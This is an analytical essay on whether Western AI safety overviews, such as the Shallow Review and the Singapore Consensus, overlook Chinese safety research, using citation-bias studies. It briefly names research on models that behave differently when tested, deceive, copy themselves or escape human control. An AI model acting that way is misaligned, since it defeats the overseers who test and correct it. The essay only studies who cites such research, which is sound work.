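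SafeWork-R1 would also have fit among the 16 outputs under "Iterative alignment at post-train-time", because its developers trained it for safety after pre-training. It might have fit even better in the AE Studio entry, whose stated aim is to find methods that improve alignment and capability at the same time. Shanghai AI Laboratory built SafeWork-R1 to do this and reports gains in both. The entry's three outputs are all AE Studio's own.

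Even so, two missing papers are very weak evidence of bias. Suppose the compilers had kept candidates at random, at the rates their own figures imply. The chance of losing both Shanghai works would be

$$(1 - 0.35)^2 \approx 0.42 \quad\text{to}\quad (1 - 0.21)^2 \approx 0.62$$

so both would be missing about half the time with no bias at all. Serious safety papers ought to do better than the average link, since the pool included a good deal of irrelevant material. But with a 50 per cent chance each, both would still be missing one time in four. The calculation also assumes that the search found the two reports in the first place. This is why the compilers' own warning, that an omission says little about a paper's relevance, deserves to be taken literally.

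The compilers have published all 3,300 candidate links, which allows a better test. If SafeWork-R1 is not among them, the search terms and the compilers' choice of whose work to follow explain its absence. If it is among them but not in the final list, either the language model or a person filtered it out. Only if a person did so would someone have looked at the work and decided against it.

### Errors and how the compilers correct them

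In a comment on the post, a reader from AE Studio pointed out the most serious mistakes in the 2025 edition. The company's three listed outputs had correct links but titles that did not exist, and a critique in the same entry had an invented title and a placeholder for a web address. The commenter suspected that text from a language model had slipped through. Another reader asked how much of the review AI had written and was told that the compilers had written all of it themselves, using language models only in the ways they had described. Those uses include extracting details such as titles from links, which may be how the false titles got in.

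The entry now has the real titles and no critique. It also contains the review's only mention of the Beijing Key Laboratory, so that cross-reference is not a strong sign that anyone looked closely at the laboratory's work.

The list has other mistakes. "Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment" has Nevan Wichers as its lead author under one heading and Said Boulite under another. "Unsupervised Elicitation" is credited to Jiaxin Wen in one place and, with a slightly longer title, to Haotian Jiang in another. The odd credits, to Boulite and Jiang, are both in the entry on synthetic data, although its list of researchers includes Wichers and Wen. Some outputs also appear twice under one heading. The 57 for red-teaming include "Agentic Misalignment" and Anthropic's auditing tool Petri twice each. A few duplicates do no harm, but because of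 the wrong names, anyone who searches the list by author could easily miss a Chinese paper or count one that doesn't exist.

The compilers ask readers to report omissions and promise to add them, and they do. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), a researcher noted that the previous edition had included his work on the "social instincts" approach but the new one didn't. He said this was fine and linked to a summary of his plans. The compilers then restored a section on the work. It names only Steve Byrnes and lists the same summary, so he was evidently the commenter. He had an entry again in 2025, and the compilers thanked him for helping with the review.

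His case shows how much contact with the compilers helps. The 2025 acknowledgements name 34 people who gave feedback or other help, including Neel Nanda, Stephen Casper and Vanessa Kosoy, whose own work the review covers. Experts who check the section on their own specialty are likely to notice when a colleague's paper is missing. None of the leading Peking or Shanghai safety researchers is among the 34, though the list ends with "and others". The Peking team could ask for an entry in a comment, as anyone can, but it would first have to know about the review and want to be included.

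## Do other Western agenda overviews do the same?

The Shallow Review lists none of the seven test cases. Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, don't cite any of them either, although five of the seven were already public when both documents came out in spring 2025. Both cite the Peking University team's survey of alignment, so at least some of their authors knew of the team. The Consensus cites none of the test cases even though people from Chinese institutions helped write it, which they did not do for the Google DeepMind paper.

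The results for other overviews are less complete. The overviews also differ in purpose, which affects how much an omission means.

### Maps of the field and plans for one organisation

Of the seven other overviews compared here, four are meant to cover the field. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) describe 18 unsolved problems and pose more than 200 research questions, each about big enough for a dissertation. They wrote mainly for newcomers who need a research topic. They call their treatment the most comprehensive to date but don't attempt a full survey of any area.

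*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is based on a conference held in Singapore in April 2025. A committee of eight drafted the text, and comments from the participants, more than 100 people from 11 countries, led to several rounds of changes. The Consensus covers technical research on general-purpose AI and leaves out policy. It sorts the research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

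The second edition of the Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues' *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, came out in July 2026. It adds a fourth area, society's resilience to misuse and failures, and a companion report on AI agents. It is too new to be a standard reference, but it is the most obvious candidate to become one among the 2026 overviews.

The last of the four, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is only partly comparable because it assesses the evidence on AI's risks, while its companion, the Singapore Consensus, covers research agendas.

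The remaining three documents set out one organisation's plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment, which it defines as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. It sets aside harm that a system causes by mistake and harm that arises when many people and systems interact.

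Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) collects and categorizes problems that members of the company's Alignment Science team considered important. The post states that the list is not comprehensive.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published two alignment agendas. In the plan for its own Alignment Team, the institute proposes to sketch safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and use them to find gaps in current approaches. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists work that an international fund would like to pay for, concentrating on areas that the institute thinks the field underrates.

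Neither a company's plan nor a funder's list has to cover everyone's work, but a funder's list has more influence on what other people do. UK AISI awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the fund's first round. Applicants may propose work that the agenda doesn't mention, and UK AISI refers them for ideas to overviews by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an American non-profit. All three organisations are Western, and at least Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe their own priorities. An applicant who followed this advice could read these three agendas and UK AISI's without coming across one by a Chinese group.

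Unlike the Shallow Review, the field maps (Anwar and colleagues and both editions of the Consensus) arrange their material by problem and cite most papers only to support a general statement. They rarely describe individual groups, even Western ones, so the lack of agenda entries for Peking University and Shanghai AI Laboratory means little. It is more useful to check whether they cite the test cases at all.

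The table lists the field maps first and the plans last. "Open" means the result still depends on a search of the full reference list.

| Overview | Date | Authors' institutions | Test cases it cites | Degree of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | September 2024 | Cambridge and over 20 others, including Peking University | Open | Open |
| Song and colleagues | May 2025 | Berkeley, Tsinghua, MIT, Mila and many others | None | Absent |
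| Bengio and colleagues, International Report | February 2026 | International, including Tsinghua | Open | Open |
| Bengio and colleagues, second Consensus | July 2026 | International, including Shanghai AI Laboratory | Not SALAD-Bench; others open | Open |
| Shah and colleagues | April 2025 | Google DeepMind | None | Absent |
| *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* | 2025 | Anthropic | Open | Open |
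| UK AISI | 2025 | UK AISI | Open | Open |

The two clear results cover only five works, since the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework and SafeWork-R1 came out later in 2025.

### What Google DeepMind cites instead

Work like the Peking team's was relevant to Shah and colleagues, whose measures against misuse include training models to refuse harmful requests and using classifiers to detect people trying to access dangerous capabilities. Their references include HarmBench and Meta's Llama Guard, which serve roughly the same purposes as SALAD-Bench and the classifier trained on BeaverTails. This fits the claim that Western overviews leave out the Chinese work, but familiarity with HarmBench and Llama Guard would be enough to explain the choice.

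Besides the Peking survey, Shah and colleagues cite an announcement by the Chinese company DeepSeek and a 2024 paper on using a game between several models to find varied attacks on language models. That paper's last author, "Y. Yang", is probably Yaodong Yang of the Peking team.

If so, the Google DeepMind paper cites the team at least twice but cites none of the four test cases. The 2024 Shallow Review did much the same when it listed ProgressGym. So the test cases may be a poor sample of what Western authors take from the team. People who write about AGI seem to find its surveys and its work on less immediate problems more useful.

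### Where the test cases would have fitted in the Consensus

Four passages in the 2025 Consensus deal with the subjects of the Peking and Shanghai papers:

- On competing preferences, Song and colleagues suggest combining social choice theory with techniques that pursue several objectives at once. They cite a 2020 paper on social choice. Safe RLHF is a technique of the second kind, though it balances two goals and not the wishes of different people.
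- On models with public parameters, they note that a few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning can often undo the safeguards, and cite three papers. "Language Models Resist Alignment" proposes an explanation for this.
- On monitoring, they give the example of a company that checks a chatbot's answers with an "unsafe-text classifier". They cite nothing for it. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF exist largely to train and test such classifiers.
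- On benchmarks, they mostly cite papers about the weaknesses of benchmarks. SALAD-Bench would have been an obvious example of a test for harmful behaviour.

These gaps would be good evidence of neglect if the Consensus cited Western papers instead, but its 148 references also leave out HarmBench, WildGuard, SORRY-Bench, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard. The Consensus says little about collecting and labelling harmful answers, whoever does it, and the Peking team's best-known work is mostly in that area.

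The third gap is the least surprising. People who want to set research priorities tend to write about what nobody can do yet, and filtering a chatbot's answers is already routine. The omission of "Language Models Resist Alignment" is harder to excuse, because it addresses a problem the Consensus describes as unsolved. Still, the three papers the Consensus cites on that problem support the point, so a fourth wasn't necessary.

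The reference list also includes the International AI Safety Report of 2025 three times and four other works twice, so it is unlikely that anyone checked it carefully for gaps. "A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework", by Siméon Campos of SaferAI and colleagues, is a different work from the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, but has almost the same title. A hasty reader could confuse the two, and an automatic search by title could easily count it as a match.

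### How the Consensus cites the Peking survey

The Consensus cites the Peking survey by Jiaming Ji and colleagues once, in a paragraph on its methods. Song and colleagues explain there that they drew research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and from "complementary recent research prioritisation frameworks", of which they name 13. These include the Peking survey, the paper by Anwar and colleagues, and documents from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the American standards institute NIST. They also include a 2023 survey of trustworthy AI whose last author, "B. Zhou", appears to be Zhou Bowen, now the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory.

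The citation credits the Peking survey as a source of ideas about what to study, not as evidence for a claim about AI or an example of a method. This is a respectable position for the team, since it places them beside the leading Western companies as people who can map the field. But the reader learns nothing from it about the team's own research programme.

The description doesn't fit very well either, because the survey mainly classifies methods rather than listing priorities. Perhaps "frameworks" is used loosely to cover any document that surveys the whole field.

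The Consensus does not cite the survey again, so it is impossible to tell which proposals, if any, came from it. However, the Consensus also cites ten of the 13 documents, including Google DeepMind's, only once. It credits the International AI Safety Report for its structure, the division into assessment, development and control. On the scale of four degrees of notice, the survey counts as cited in support.

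Other Chinese references are less prominent. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model is cited as an example of distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. Two papers co-written by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are cited in support of a remark about how institutions might adapt if AI systems come to act as autonomous entities.

Song and colleagues treat one Western paper much better. In a passage on the risk of losing control of AI, they write that "an MIT group (Engels) outlined a research program" for measuring how reliably weaker systems can oversee stronger ones. The sentence identifies the group and its aim, which is most of what an agenda entry contains. Max Tegmark, who helped plan and write the Consensus, co-wrote the MIT paper, as did two other Consensus contributors, Joshua Engels and Subhash Kantamneni.

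The paper is relevant to the passage, and citing it is not improper. But a similar sentence could have cited Safe RLHF, saying that a Peking University group has a programme for training models under a limit on harm. When the Consensus was being written, a colleague could describe the MIT work as a programme, but apparently nobody did the same for the Peking University work.

### Does taking part lead to citations?

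At least 15 people from Chinese organisations took part in the 2025 Consensus, including eight from Tsinghua University, two from Shanghai AI Laboratory and one, Juntao Dai, from BAAI. Nobody listed Peking University as an affiliation, but Dai is almost certainly the Juntao Dai who co-wrote BeaverTails and led the Safe RLHF paper under the name Josef Dai.

If that is right, Safe RLHF's lead author was a listed contributor with several opportunities to comment on a document that cites neither paper. He may not have asked for a citation, or he may have asked without success.

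Yi Zeng was also a contributor, and the Consensus cites two of his papers. It cites more work by people who had a larger role in the writing. Stephen Casper, then at MIT, was one of the five writing coordinators, and he wrote or co-wrote at least eight of the works in the reference list. Tegmark, another coordinator, has at least four. People tend to cite the work they know best, and Casper has written extensively on these subjects. None of the five coordinators worked at a Chinese institution, so none of the people doing the writing knew the Peking papers that well.

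The second edition is a better test because Chinese organisations had more say in it. They supplied five of the 14 steering committee members, including Zhou Bowen, compared with two of the eight planning committee members in 2025. One of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, works at Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The contributors also include Jing Shao, a corresponding author of SALAD-Bench.

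Bengio and colleagues don't cite SALAD-Bench in the second edition. If they cite any of the seven works, it is probably the Framework, since it is built around red lines and they call for research on clear red lines for loss of control.

Xudong Pan of Fudan University, another contributor to the second edition, seems to have fared better than Shao. The references include two papers that list an "X. Pan" as an author, one on models that behave differently when they detect a safety test and the other on agents that improve their own hacking methods. Taking part seems to have helped, but there are other possible explanations. Both papers came out after the 2025 edition, so it could not have cited them. Models that detect tests are also among the second edition's main concerns, so the first paper might have been cited without Pan's help.

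The other two field maps also had Chinese participants. Zhaowei Zhang of Peking University is one of 14 people whom Anwar and colleagues credit with a major contribution. Their introduction names five earlier papers that set out basic problems in AI safety, but not the Peking survey, which was published the year before. This is only a weak sign of neglect, because the paper has a separate section on prior work. The International Report by Bengio and colleagues lists 93 authors, at least four of whom work at Chinese organisations: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng and Kwan Yee Ng.

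All four field maps therefore had Chinese participants, and the three plans appear to have had none, so the effect of participation cannot be separated from the effect of the document's purpose. If the field maps turned out to cite more Chinese work, it might be because Chinese colleagues had recommended it, or equally because an overview of a whole field cites more work of every kind than a company's plan does.

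Seven documents are also too few. The 2025 Consensus cites none of the test cases, which already counts against the idea that participation helps. The best result still possible for that idea is that the other three field maps each cite at least one test case and that none of the plans do. There are 35 ways to choose three documents from seven, and in four of them all three are field maps:

$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}}{\binom{7}{3}} = \frac{4}{35} \approx 0.11$$

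Chance alone would therefore produce this result about 11 per cent of the time.

Even that calculation is too generous, because it assumes the documents are independent. Yoshua Bengio and Stephen Casper worked on all four field maps. Sören Mindermann, a writing coordinator of the first Consensus and a lead writer of the second, also helped write the International Report. The 13 sources of the 2025 Consensus include three of the other six overviews. When the same few people write several overviews and use earlier ones as sources, a paper they miss in the first can easily be left out of the later ones.

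## Do American and European AI papers cite Chinese papers less in general?

American papers cite Chinese research less than its volume would predict, both in AI and in science generally. European practice varies more by country. An overview that omits Safe RLHF or SALAD-Bench may therefore reflect a citation pattern that extends well beyond AI safety. Estimates of its strength depend considerably on how researchers calculate expected citations.

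### Ten years of NeurIPS papers

The most relevant measurement comes from *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which started with the 9,460 papers from 2012 to 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The team took each paper's references from the search engine Semantic Scholar and looked up the authors' institutions in AMiner, a database from a Chinese company. A program assigned an institution to a region if its name included a country or a common Chinese city or region. The team assigned others using an existing list and 364 rules it added by hand. It left out multinational companies such as Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Huawei because their authors rarely state which office they work in.

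Zhao and colleagues excluded more than four fifths of the papers. They dropped 4,038 because AMiner had no entry for any of their authors, which left 5,422. They then removed papers from outside the United States, Europe and China, and papers with authors from more than one region, which left 1,792. Excluding cross-regional papers probably removed many of those that connect the American and Chinese literatures.

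American papers made up 60 per cent of the final set and Chinese papers 34 per cent, which leaves about 6 per cent for Europe. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that papers cite a region in proportion to its share of the set.

| Citing papers | Cited papers | Share of citations (%) | Share of the set (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Chinese | 9 | 34 | 0.26 |
| Chinese | American | 34 | 60 | 0.57 |
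| American | American | 41 | 60 | 0.68 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 21 | 34 | 0.62 |

American papers cited Chinese work at about a quarter of the proportional rate, while Chinese papers cited American work at more than half of it. The proportional rate is not a realistic standard, though, because American papers cited even other American papers at only 0.68 of it. Only half of the citations in American papers went to American or Chinese work. Some of the rest went to European papers, and some probably went to papers outside the three regions.

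The Chinese share of the set also looks too high. Zhao and colleagues report that Chinese institutions produced 13.6 per cent of all NeurIPS papers in 2020 and 17.5 per cent in 2021, and presumably less in earlier years. The team acknowledges that using a Chinese database probably skewed the sample towards Chinese papers. Leaving out companies such as Google and Microsoft may also have removed many American papers. If the true Chinese share were 17.5 per cent, the first ratio in the table would be 0.51, close to the 0.57 in the other direction, although the American share would need correcting too.

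Comparing how American and Chinese papers cite the same body of work can avoid this problem. Chinese research receives 21 per cent of the citations in Chinese papers but only 9 per cent in American ones. The drop is proportionally much smaller for American research, which receives 41 per cent of the citations in American papers and 34 per cent in Chinese ones. The asymmetry therefore remains, but it could mean either that American researchers overlook good Chinese papers or that Chinese researchers cite their compatriots too readily. European papers also rarely cite Chinese work, which fits both explanations.

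### Older papers and different topics

Papers cite older work, and Chinese institutions produced a smaller share of that work than of current papers. A researcher who ignored country when choosing references would therefore still cite proportionally fewer Chinese papers than the current conference programme contains. Zhao and colleagues mention this problem but do not correct for it.

Researchers in the two countries may also work on different topics. Zhao and colleagues give the example of tracking many people at once in video, an active field in China that many North American researchers avoid because of concerns about surveillance. Duke University withdrew a dataset of this kind because its makers had filmed students without their consent, but researchers in China kept using it.

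At a coarser level, American and Chinese research interests look similar. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2019) counted English-language papers by keyword. It found that the mix of topics in Chinese research in the 2000s resembled the American mix of the 1990s, but that the two have been close since about 2010. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) dates the end of the lag to 2018.

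These comparisons weaken the topic explanation but don't rule it out. "Neural network" is one of the keywords that Ish and colleagues used, and two people can both work on neural networks without having any reason to cite each other. Zhao and colleagues give one hand-picked example that counts against the topic explanation. Deep Forests, a general machine-learning method from Nanjing University with no obvious ties to local concerns, had over 600 citations, mostly from Chinese researchers.

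### Comparing similar papers

Research on natural language processing is closer to the work of the Peking and Shanghai groups. In *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022) studied about 70,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, where PKU-SafeRLHF later appeared. They used a program to identify each paper's country from its title page. In a sample of 1,000 papers, the program's output exactly matched their own labels 84.5 per cent of the time.

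Papers from some countries received many more citations than others, and the differences remained within the same venue or subfield. Among the ten countries that publish most, the gap between the highest and lowest average citations per paper grew from 6.31 in 2000 to 15.11 in 2021. Medians differed much less. In 2021 the median was 6 for American papers and 3 for Indian ones, so a few very highly cited papers account for much of the American lead.

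Each of the ten countries cited its own work most. All of them also cited the United States, Britain, Germany and Canada heavily, but not China, although China's average was rising faster than before. Rungta and colleagues do not try to explain the differences. They found that references had become more evenly spread across countries since 2000, which goes against the idea of a fixed Western habit.

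The most careful attempt to allow for quality is Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay's *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2022), which studies chemistry, a field in which China has long been strong. Before any adjustment, an article from a Chinese research group received an average of 0.94 citations from American papers, about half the 1.92 received by an article from another foreign country. Allowing for the year of publication reduced the gap from 48 to 34 per cent, and comparing articles within the same journals reduced it further, to 24 per cent.

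Articles in the same journal can still differ in quality, so the team turned to 751 of the world's most productive chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China. They matched each Chinese article with similar ones from elsewhere on five points:

- the journal
- the year of publication
- the number of authors
- roughly when the senior author finished a doctorate
- the number of citations from outside the United States, after reducing the weight of citations from the article's own country

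They then used a text-matching tool to find later American papers on closely related subjects and checked whether these cited the Chinese article or its match. The Chinese article was 28 per cent less likely to be cited. The matching uses citations from third countries to measure quality. If researchers in those countries also neglect Chinese work, the Chinese articles were better than their matches, and the true gap is larger than 28 per cent.

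Prejudice against Chinese people does not seem to be the cause, because researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China faced no similar discount. For researchers in China who had trained in the United States, the discount was about half as large. This suggests that personal contacts matter, as they did for people whose work the Shallow Review restored or corrected. Yaodong Yang of the Peking team earned his doctorate in London, so British contacts may have helped him in the same way, but Qiu and colleagues measured only American citations.

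### Newer measurements

Two studies from 2026 cover far more papers. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, analysed 39 million publications from 2000 to 2022, in all fields. They estimated how many citations the papers of one city should give to those of another:

$$\text{expected citations} = \alpha\, f(t)\, \frac{n_i\, n_j\, \theta_j}{d^{\beta}}\, C$$

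Here nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of papers from the citing and cited cities, and θⱼ is the general tendency of the cited city's work to attract citations. The function f(t) adjusts for the age of the cited work, d is the distance between the cities, β determines how much distance matters, and the constant α sets the overall level. C is the citing country's preference for the cited country after accounting for these factors.

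On this measure, other countries' preference for citing Chinese work has risen since 2000 but is still negative overall, while their preference for American work is strongly positive. Chinese papers have a much stronger tendency to cite American work than American papers have to cite Chinese work. The pattern holds across disciplines, so it probably applies to AI safety to some degree. However, a low θ for Chinese cities and a low C for China would affect the data similarly, and the model needs assumptions to distinguish them. Some of the apparent national preference could therefore be a difference in quality.

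*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) covers about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. It compares the citations between countries with 500 random networks for each year. These networks keep, on average, each country's total citations and number of partners. The United States and China cited each other less than the random networks predicted, and the gap grew between 2000 and 2021. Citations between them also rose over that period, but more slowly than expected. The study combines citations in both directions, so it can't show whether American or Chinese researchers are more responsible for the gap.

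It also shows why "the West" is too broad a category for this subject. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, in both citations and joint papers, while France, Italy, the Netherlands and Canada moved closer to both countries. If overviews followed the same pattern, a French or Dutch one would be more likely to include Chinese work than a British one, but most of the overviews compared here have strong American or British connections.

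### Do Chinese researchers cite each other too much?

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports that China now leads in both the volume of AI research and highly cited AI research. However, it cautions that citation counts also depend on the size and habits of a country's research community.

Two recent studies seem to disagree about citation habits. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, examined citations to articles in 461 leading English-language journals. Chinese articles received 57.2 per cent of their citations from China, and American articles received 37.1 per cent from the United States. The team subtracted each country's share of world publications from these percentages to get its "home bias", which was 42.3 percentage points for China and 15.9 for the United States. China had the largest home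 bias of any country, and it had grown since 2000.

*China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from over 44 million publications. Deng, Ma and Liu shuffled the links between papers at random, keeping the publication years and the number of citations each paper gave and received. They divided the actual share of citations to work from the same country by the share in the shuffled network. Chinese researchers still favoured Chinese work, but no more strongly than researchers in other major countries favoured their own, and the preference was shrinking.

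Much of the disagreement about the trend could arise because one measure of home bias subtracts the share of citations expected by chance from the actual share, while the other divides by it. Suppose a country gets 30 per cent of its citations from home when chance would give 2 per cent, and years later gets 60 per cent when chance would give 20. By subtraction, its home bias has risen from 28 to 40 percentage points, but by division it has fallen from 15 times the expected share to 3 times. China's rapid growth would produce the same kind of effect.

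Dividing by share of publications does not settle the comparison with the United States, however. The figures in *Paper tiger?* imply that China gets about 3.8 times as many home citations as its share of publications would predict, and the United States about 1.75 times. Differences in which journals are counted and how publication years are treated may explain the rest. Deng and colleagues match the years of citing and cited papers, which matters because China's output has grown so fast. They do not allow for differences between fields, so some of the remaining preference may reflect China's strength in particular subjects.

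Neither study directly measures how Western researchers treat Chinese work. A Chinese paper can have a high share of home citations because Chinese colleagues cite it often or because foreigners rarely cite it. The chemistry results suggest that a lack of foreign citations is at least part of the reason.

### What a general habit would predict

The papers in the NeurIPS and chemistry studies appeared in English and in the same venues as Western work, so language alone cannot explain the gap. Qiu and colleagues also found that adjusting for distance and language similarity hardly changed China's home bias. Language may still matter in person. Zhao and colleagues mention a prominent professor who advised students to skip talks by Chinese authors, saying the talks would be hard to follow or of poor quality.

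A general habit would make it more likely for an overview to miss all the Chinese test cases, but perhaps not by very much. Suppose that a Western paper of similar quality has a 20 per cent chance of a citation in a given overview. The discount of 28 per cent from chemistry would reduce this to 14.4 per cent. For five works, the chance that the overview cites none of them would then rise from

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.856^5 \approx 0.46$$

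if each citation is independent of the others. The NeurIPS ratios suggest a stronger effect, since American papers cited Chinese work at about 39 per cent of the rate at which they cited American work. This would lower the chance of a citation to 7.8 per cent and raise the chance of missing all five to about 67 per cent. But even five Western papers would be missing a third of the time.

The same habit should also reduce citations in benchmark papers, yet all four of the benchmark and classifier papers examined earlier used something from the Peking or Shanghai groups. This counts against a very strong general habit but not a moderate one. BeaverTails could be widely used and still have fewer Western citations than an American dataset of the same size, age and quality would have. To find out, someone would have to compare it with a matched American dataset, as Qiu and colleagues did with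 chemistry articles.

Habit also has less influence on citations in benchmark papers, which have to cite whatever data they use, than in overviews, which can usually cite a familiar paper from several that support a point. A mild preference for familiar papers could therefore have little effect on benchmark papers and a much larger one on overviews, even if nobody had judged the Chinese research programmes unimportant.

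## Is the work left out for its subject, its quality or its politics?

A general tendency to cite Chinese papers less often would affect every field. It doesn't explain why people who compile safety overviews choose one paper over another, and they may have reasons specific to safety. They might think the Chinese papers address the wrong risks or mostly repeat Western ideas. They might distrust labs that depend on the Chinese state, or not know the people who work there.

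### Is the work about the wrong risks?

Overviews of AGI safety concentrate on systems that deceive people, escape their control or become too capable for them to supervise. BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and SALAD-Bench mostly concern whether a chatbot gives harmful answers. Someone compiling an overview could think well of all three and still leave them out because of their subject.

The word "safety" adds to the difficulty. Concordia AI explains in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that the usual Chinese term covers both safety (preventing broad harm from AI) and security (protecting AI systems from attack), so a Chinese group can call its work AI safety when a Western compiler would call it something else.

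Official priorities in China also seem to support this explanation. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered it unlikely to happen soon. In 2025, AI Frontiers called China's efforts against catastrophic risks from advanced AI "zygotic".

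But researchers don't always follow official priorities. Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on the safety of large models and of AI for scientific research. It released the latest edition of its report on the field in July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The podcaster Nathan Labenz visited China that month. According to the notes to *Nathan Goes to China*, his episode of The Cognitive Revolution about the trip, the number of papers added to the database rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Labenz puts the output of the United States and other English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred papers a month.

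His figure for 2023 may be too low. In its 2024 edition, Concordia AI counted an average of six papers a month over seven months of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. On those numbers, output has still grown very fast, but about ninefold rather than the more than tenfold stated in the notes.

The 2024 edition also sorts the papers by topic. Alignment was the most common topic, and had expanded from improving RLHF to questions such as how to align several AI agents that work together. Besides toxicity and bias, tests of models had begun to cover power-seeking and help with chemical or biological weapons. Interpretability papers were scarce, partly because the database leaves out work on smaller models, which much interpretability research uses. Western overviews devote a lot of space to interpretability, so this shortage would reduce the number of Chinese papers in them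 even if the compilers were perfectly fair.

Concordia AI included only papers that it considered relevant to frontier safety, which makes a rough test possible. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about one in ten papers in the database. Suppose that Chinese output had stayed at 15 papers a month. The year covered by the 2025 Shallow Review would then have produced about 180 papers, 18 of them from the laboratory. The compilers kept at least 21 per cent of their candidates, so they would have listed about four of the 18, but only one paper from the laboratory is confirmed. If each paper had a 21 per cent chance, the probability of one or none would be

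$$0.79^{18} + 18 \times 0.21 \times 0.79^{17} \approx 0.08$$

This makes chance a less plausible explanation than it was for two missing reports. However, the true count may be higher than one. Concordia AI also counts work on watermarks and deepfake detection, which the compilers may have considered out of scope, and their search may not have found all 18 papers.

Some Chinese work would clearly meet a stricter definition of AGI safety. OpenEval, from Tianjin University, tests models for power-seeking and self-awareness. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers papers on superalignment, the problem of aligning systems more capable than people. *AI Safety in China #23* mentions a paper that measures the risk of AI agents copying themselves. The one confirmed Shanghai paper in the 2025 Shallow Review, on collusion among agents, would also meet the stricter definition. This fits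 well with the explanation that work is left out for its subject, since the compilers included the laboratory's paper on agents but not its work on making a single model answer safely.

Subject alone does not explain why SALAD-Bench is left out, because the overviews include Western papers on the same subject. The 2024 Shallow Review lists HarmBench and WildGuard, and Google DeepMind's plan cites HarmBench and Llama Guard, all of which deal with harmful requests or answers. SALAD-Bench does too, and its categories include malware, attacks on critical infrastructure, and biological and chemical harm.

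The 2025 Shallow Review's entry on self-replication, which lists three outputs, offers a small test. Chinese researchers have published on this topic since at least December 2024, and it is clearly within the review's scope. If none of the three outputs is Chinese, that would count against the subject explanation. If one or two are, the compilers evidently had no trouble finding Chinese work on a risk they cared about.

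### Does the work mostly follow Western ideas?

In 2023, some people on English-language forums argued that China had almost no technical alignment research and that its few enthusiasts mostly translated or repeated Western ideas. Others replied that this argument rested on little evidence and that China was too big for one person's impressions to settle the matter. Whatever the truth was then, the claim that China has almost no such research is now out of date. Five of the seven test cases appeared after 2023, and by 2026 more Chinese safety papers were appearing in a single month than in half of 2023.

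The complaint about originality is harder to dismiss. The Cognitive Revolution's notes describe recent Chinese papers as near one-to-one analogues of Western ones and give several pairs:

| Subject | Chinese work | Western counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Models copying themselves | Paper, December 2024 | Palisade Research |
| Models behaving differently in tests | Paper, May 2025 | Anthropic |
| Safety that keeps pace with capability | R²AI, September 2025 | "Guaranteed Safe AI", May 2024 |
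| Deception | DeceptionBench, October 2025 | Apollo Research |
| Isolating dangerous knowledge inside a model | Conference talk, July 2026 | AE Studio and Anthropic, July 2026 |

Labenz also attended the launch of an AI safety centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The slides showed the logos of Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and other Western organisations as earlier work and inspiration. He asked several people whether anyone was trying to base alignment on Chinese philosophy, perhaps with a Confucian counterpart to Anthropic's written principles, but found nobody who was. One professor told him that the researchers were all engineers and none had really studied philosophy.

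ChinaTalk suggests a reason for this. A young Western researcher can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor the leading companies consider important. China has few such independent organisations, and research inside state institutions is more hierarchical. New approaches that begin as one person's odd project will therefore be rarer there. Many of the approaches listed in the Shallow Review began in much that way, including Steve Byrnes's.

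But not all the pairs in the table support the claim. The Chinese paper on self-replication came out about 17 months before one of Palisade's researchers discussed its work on the subject on Labenz's podcast, so it is hard to treat the paper as an imitation of that work. According to the notes on the last pair, the Chinese team seemed to have reached the idea independently, although an earlier Western paper had explored something similar in 2024. The R²AI paper cites the Western agenda in its opening paragraph, but researchers normally begin by citing the work they are building on.

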